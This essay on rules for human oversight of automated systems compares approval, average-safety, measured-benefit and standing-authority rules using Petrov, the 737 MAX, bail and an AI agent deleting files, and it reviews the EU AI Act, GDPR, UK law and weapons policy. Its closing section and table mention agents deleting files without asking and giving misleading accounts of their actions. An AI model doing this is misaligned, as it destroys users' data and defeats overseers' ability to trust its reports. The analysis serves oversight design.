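- Average-safety rule: a person takes part in each operation unless tests show that the machine alone does less harm on average than the person and the machine together.
- Listed-feature rule: a person takes part wherever the decision has a feature on an official list, such as being irreversible, unfamiliar to the machine or dependent on values.
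- Measured-benefit rule: a person takes part only where tests show that p·d·L is greater than (1 − p)·f·W + k, meaning that correct overrides are worth more than wrong overrides and the cost of checking combined.
- Standing-authority rule: named people can always stop, restrict or change the system, but nobody has to take part in each operation.

People often state the average-safety rule more loosely, comparing the machine with a person working alone. That version can remove people who are useful. In the spinal X-ray study described earlier, the AI would have beaten the orthopaedists if it had been only two points more accurate. The looser rule would then have removed them, even if the orthopaedists and the AI together were still eight points more accurate than the AI alone.

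The average-safety rule and the measured-benefit rule give much the same answer when the data are good, but without data the first keeps the person and the second removes them.

### The rules in four cases

| Rule | Petrov | 737 MAX | Bail | AI agent deleting files | Could anyone have applied it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | An officer confirms each warning | Pilots approve each MCAS input | A judge decides every case | The user approves every command | Yes |
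| Average-safety | The officer stays, because nobody could test the system on a real attack | Pilots stay, because MCAS can't fly the aircraft | The algorithm replaces judges where tests favour it | The agent acts alone once tests favour it | Yes, though for Petrov only by default |
| Listed-feature | The officer stays, because nobody can recall a missile | Pilots stay, because nobody can undo a crash | The judge stays, because the decision depends on values | The user approves permanent deletions | Yes, once someone has written the list |
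| Measured-benefit | No officer, for lack of evidence | Pilots keep the override if realistic tests show that it helps | Only judges with a good record can override | The user approves actions that people judge well in tests | Yes, though for Petrov only by default |
| Standing-authority | Leaders can disconnect the satellites | Regulators can ground the aircraft | Legislators can change the cut-off | The user can stop the agent and restore files | Yes |

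In Petrov's case, whether an officer stays at the console depends on each rule's default when evidence is missing. No test could show whether officers would believe a real warning. Without that evidence, the measured-benefit rule would have left nobody at the console, while the average-safety rule would have kept an officer there. No rule in the table would have required Soviet officials to launch a second satellite.

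Boeing kept pilots in the cockpit and gave them an override, as most of these rules would require, and 346 people still died. A rule about whether a person stays can't show whether the machine is safe enough to use with that person. The measured-benefit rule comes closest, because it would have made Boeing test how pilots respond to a false sensor reading and all the alarms it causes. The override would have passed the test easily, since switching MCAS off unnecessarily did little harm. But the test would also have given Boeing an estimate of d, the share of errors corrected, to compare with the roughly 99% that the aircraft needed.

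Requiring pilots to approve each MCAS input before it moved the stabiliser might have saved both aircraft. However, MCAS was meant to act during steep or sharply turning flight, when a pilot has little attention to spare for a prompt.

For bail, the listed-feature rule protects every judge, including the 90% in one city who did worse than the algorithm. The measured-benefit rule would let a court keep the judges whose overrides help, since judges' past performance predicted their later performance. But a court can't apply it until someone has decided how to weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other.

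The listed-feature rule looks best for the agent, because a prompt that appears only before permanent deletions is rare enough for users to take seriously. But the software has to recognise a permanent deletion, and an agent that is deleting a user's home folder may appear to be deleting one oddly named file. The standing-authority rule helps only if the user notices the damage while a copy still exists.

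### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly combines a list with standing authority. It defines "high-risk" systems largely by their area of use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

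Article 14 doesn't name error rates, time or reversibility, although "risks" and "context" could include all of them. It assumes that a safe state exists, which isn't true of an airliner or of a battery under attack, but it requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". It also warns overseers about relying too much on the machine, but not about changing outputs that were right. The doctors in the kidney trial needed the missing warning more, because they lost accuracy mainly by sticking to their own wrong answers.

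The Act does require approval each time for one use. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because if each checker accepts 30% of false matches, two independent checkers will both accept only 9%, but the figure stays at 30% if the second copies the first. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match can be especially harmful in those areas.

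None of this is binding yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

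When the rules apply, inspectors will have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but can lead inspectors to pass oversight that doesn't work, with experiments on real overseers, which are expensive and hard to transfer from one workplace to another. For example, an inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it at the right time.

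### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, uses two features: how much a decision affects someone, and whether software made it alone. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person affected can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

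The word "solely" lets an organisation avoid the rule easily, by having a clerk sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The UK has replaced Article 22. Under *Automated decision-making*, a section of its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new version took effect on 5 February 2026 and makes fully automated decisions easier to use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside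 Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

A right to challenge a decision brings in a person only after it is made, and only when someone complains. This can work well for a refused loan, which the lender can still grant a week later. It protects people less if they don't know anything went wrong, or if they can't wait.

The word "meaningful" closes the loophole only if someone can tell a meaningful review from an empty one. ICO (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), let a government minister declare by regulation whether a certain kind of involvement counts as meaningful. Such a regulation would make the rule easier to apply beforehand, but it would also let the minister approve a review that changes nothing,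 since the test is not whether the reviewer corrects errors.

### Weapons and the exception for speed

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials have to review most new weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are exempt from this review if they target equipment and an operator supervises them.

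The exemption treats lack of time as a reason to require less from people. That is sensible, but the Patriot shootdowns show why speed can't be the only test. The computer mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile, so a rule limiting targets to equipment would not have protected the crew.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. Nine days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. "Control" could mean approving each operation or just being able to stop the system. Unless an agreement specifies which, each country would be free to choose the less demanding meaning.

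### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies rely on that oversight, they make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm and to avoid responsibility when the algorithm harms someone.

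Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify that choice and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could go ahead only after democratic review and approval of its reasons.

People sometimes oversee machines well, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did when they caught faulty risk scores. Green's proposal can allow for such cases, because an agency with evidence like this could present it.

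Another reply is that overseers may fail because employers design their jobs badly. *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) cites Green, who told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A mandate could set a minimum time per case, but this would raise the cost of review and might not help reviewers who open the right evidence and still accept the wrong answer, as many of the students did in the life-support experiment.

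Removing poor human review before fixing the automated system can also be dangerous. In Michigan, 93% of the MIDAS system's fraud accusations were wrong when nobody reviewed them, compared with 44% when someone did. Green could fairly answer that both error rates are intolerable and that the state should never have adopted the system. That seems right to me for a new system, but if one is already sending out accusations, I would keep the reviewers until somebody switches it off.

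### Waiting for a machine that is better than people

Some human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, would demand more of the machine instead of the overseer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People stop checking a machine carefully when it is usually right.
2. Training and warnings don't reliably prevent this.
3. A machine that is good but not excellent is therefore the most dangerous kind to put under human supervision.
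4. For high-stakes decisions, we should generally wait until the machine is much better than a skilled person, because it then matters little if people defer to it.

The argument allows for two alternatives. Designers can give the machine only the parts of a task that it does almost perfectly and leave the person real work on the rest. They can also use an obviously unreliable machine, on the theory that its users will stay alert.

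Using a less reliable machine to keep its reviewer alert rarely reduces the errors that remain. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and its complacent reviewer catches 3, leaving 7. A worse machine makes 100 errors and its alert reviewer catches 80, leaving 20. The worse machine leaves fewer errors only if it is nearly as good as the better one. If it made 20 errors and its reviewer still caught 80% of them, 4 would remain. These figures leave out wrong overrides, which an alert reviewer may make more often.

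Dividing the task between software and staff has been a better design. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation receives about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it planned software that could accept simple claims but not decline any. Staff handled anything unclear or complicated. If the software wrongly accepted a claim, the corporation lost some money, but the software couldn't wrongly deny anyone payment for treatment.

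A machine can also be better than people on average but much worse on some kinds of case. Suppose it errs on 2% of 900 familiar cases and 20% of 100 unfamiliar ones, for 38 errors in total. A person who errs on 5% of both kinds would make 50 errors, but giving that person the unfamiliar cases and leaving the rest to the machine would cut the total to 23. An organisation can use decision features to divide the cases before testing. It can then check whether the machine is better than people on permanent deletions, or on claims from a new region, instead of relying on one average.

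### Who classifies the decision?

A rule based on listed features gives a lot of power to whoever decides whether a case has them. Under the AI Act, that is often the company that makes the system. The European Commission's *Article 6* lets a provider decide that its listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or doing preparatory work for an assessment. The law firm Freshfields calls this self-declaration. But a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

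If software summarises asylum interviews for the official who decides the claim, its maker could call this a preparatory task. But the official may refuse a claim without knowing about a death threat that the summary left out, and the maker has a financial reason to think this unlikely.

The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, so others can challenge the choice. The July 2026 amendment kept registration compulsory but reduced the information required, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

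The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification also starts from the maker's own account of what a product is for. The amendment says that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant only to assist users or improve performance doesn't qualify. Aircraft fall under separate rules, but MCAS shows the danger of relying on the maker's account, since a maker could have described it as a handling aid.

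A regulator could reduce this risk by classifying systems itself, or by checking a random sample of the makers' classifications. Either would require expert staff, and the EU postponed its rules partly because national authorities weren't ready.

### Evidence from people with a stake in it

The average-safety rule rewards a company for showing that its machine is safer, since the company can then stop paying for reviewers. Suppose a machine is exactly as safe as the arrangement it would replace, and each trial has a 5% chance of favouring it by luck. A company that runs 20 independent trials has a 64% chance of getting at least one favourable result to publish. Registering trials in advance, as medical researchers do, would make it harder to hide the unfavourable results.

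A less obvious weakness of the measured-benefit rule is that the employer controls how well the reviewers perform. If a bank gives its staff ten seconds per case, they will catch few errors, and the bank can cite the result as evidence that people add nothing. Staff have the opposite incentive, and a professional body protecting its members' jobs could design a test around the few errors its members always catch. A fair test would need someone independent of both sides to choose the cases and set reasonable working conditions.

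### Decisions that change while the machine runs

A classification made before a system is released can be out of date within minutes. An agent may spend an hour drafting documents, which is easy to undo, and then email one to a customer. Neither the agent nor the user has changed, but the action is now irreversible.

Mitchell and colleagues note that developers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that thorough testing of agents costs too much for most companies. Evidence about average safety therefore covers only part of what an agent will do, and a model update can make that evidence obsolete.

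A rule can apply to an action instead of a product. For example, software can hold every message to an outside address for human review, whatever task the agent is doing. The EU's draft guidelines address a similar problem for agents that work together. As Freshfields describes them, a component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is truly separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. Otherwise, a company could split one high-risk decision among several programs and claim that none of them is high-risk.

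### Disasters too rare to measure

To be 95% sure that a machine causes a disaster less than once in a million decisions, an organisation would have to observe about three million decisions without a disaster. At 10,000 decisions a year, that would take 300 years. Comparing the machine with a person would take even longer, because the person's disasters are also rare.

Testers can create the dangerous situation deliberately, as Boeing could have done in its simulator. But like planting errors, this tests people only on failures that someone has thought of.

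When the evidence doesn't show whether a person improves outcomes, the organisation still has to choose a default. Keeping the person makes most sense if their wrong overrides do little harm, since even a small chance of preventing a disaster may then justify their salary. This argument doesn't apply if the person could cause a disaster by overriding a machine that was right, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

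### Skills that disappear

A trial in which the machine does better usually compares it with people who still do the work, and nobody can repeat that comparison fairly ten years after those people stop. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an AI agent's help may never acquire the skill to oversee it. They also describe a feedback loop in which developers train models on feedback from overseers whose judgement has already declined.

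Removing people is therefore partly irreversible, so the value of waiting applies to it as it does to flooding a valley. An organisation can remove people in stages and keep some of them practised at making the decisions. If an insurer's staff decide a random 5% of 10,000 claims a year without seeing the software's answer, they practise on 500 cases and the insurer can regularly compare their decisions with the software's.

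The standing-authority rule also depends on people handling ordinary cases. A manager who can switch a system off needs to know when to do so, and these people often provide the warning. Without them, the manager may learn of a fault only from the people it has harmed.

### Fixed rules and exceptions

A fixed rule will sometimes require a person who does harm, or exclude one who would have helped. A manager could instead decide case by case whether to involve someone, but the manager's overrides can also be right or wrong. Suppose a fixed rule chooses the right arrangement in 950 of 1,000 cases. A manager who can make exceptions corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but also makes needless exceptions in 10% of the 950 cases the rule got right. The number of wrong arrangements rises from 50 to 115.

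Meehl and his colleagues saw this problem in clinicians who overrode formulas, and managers under pressure to save money may be more prone to it. Fixed rules, such as the one requiring pilots to follow their collision-avoidance system, are also easier to inspect and practise.

Case-by-case judgement is better where the relevant facts vary a lot and there is time to consider them. Green connects this to an older choice between rules and discretion. An algorithm may suit a decision that should follow the same rule for everyone. When a decision calls for discretion, having a person approve an algorithm's output may not be enough, because the person starts from an answer that left out whatever made the case unusual.

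Some systems already leave part of this judgement to an AI. Mitchell and colleagues note that Anthropic's approach to user control relies partly on the agent deciding when to bring the user back in. The agent can respond to features that no fixed list anticipated, but it may fail to ask in the cases it misunderstands. Agents can also give misleading accounts of what they have done. If an agent recognises 90% of permanent deletions and asks before each of those, the other 10% will happen without a prompt. If the file system keeps a copy of everything the agent deletes, the files can be recovered whether or not the agent asked first.
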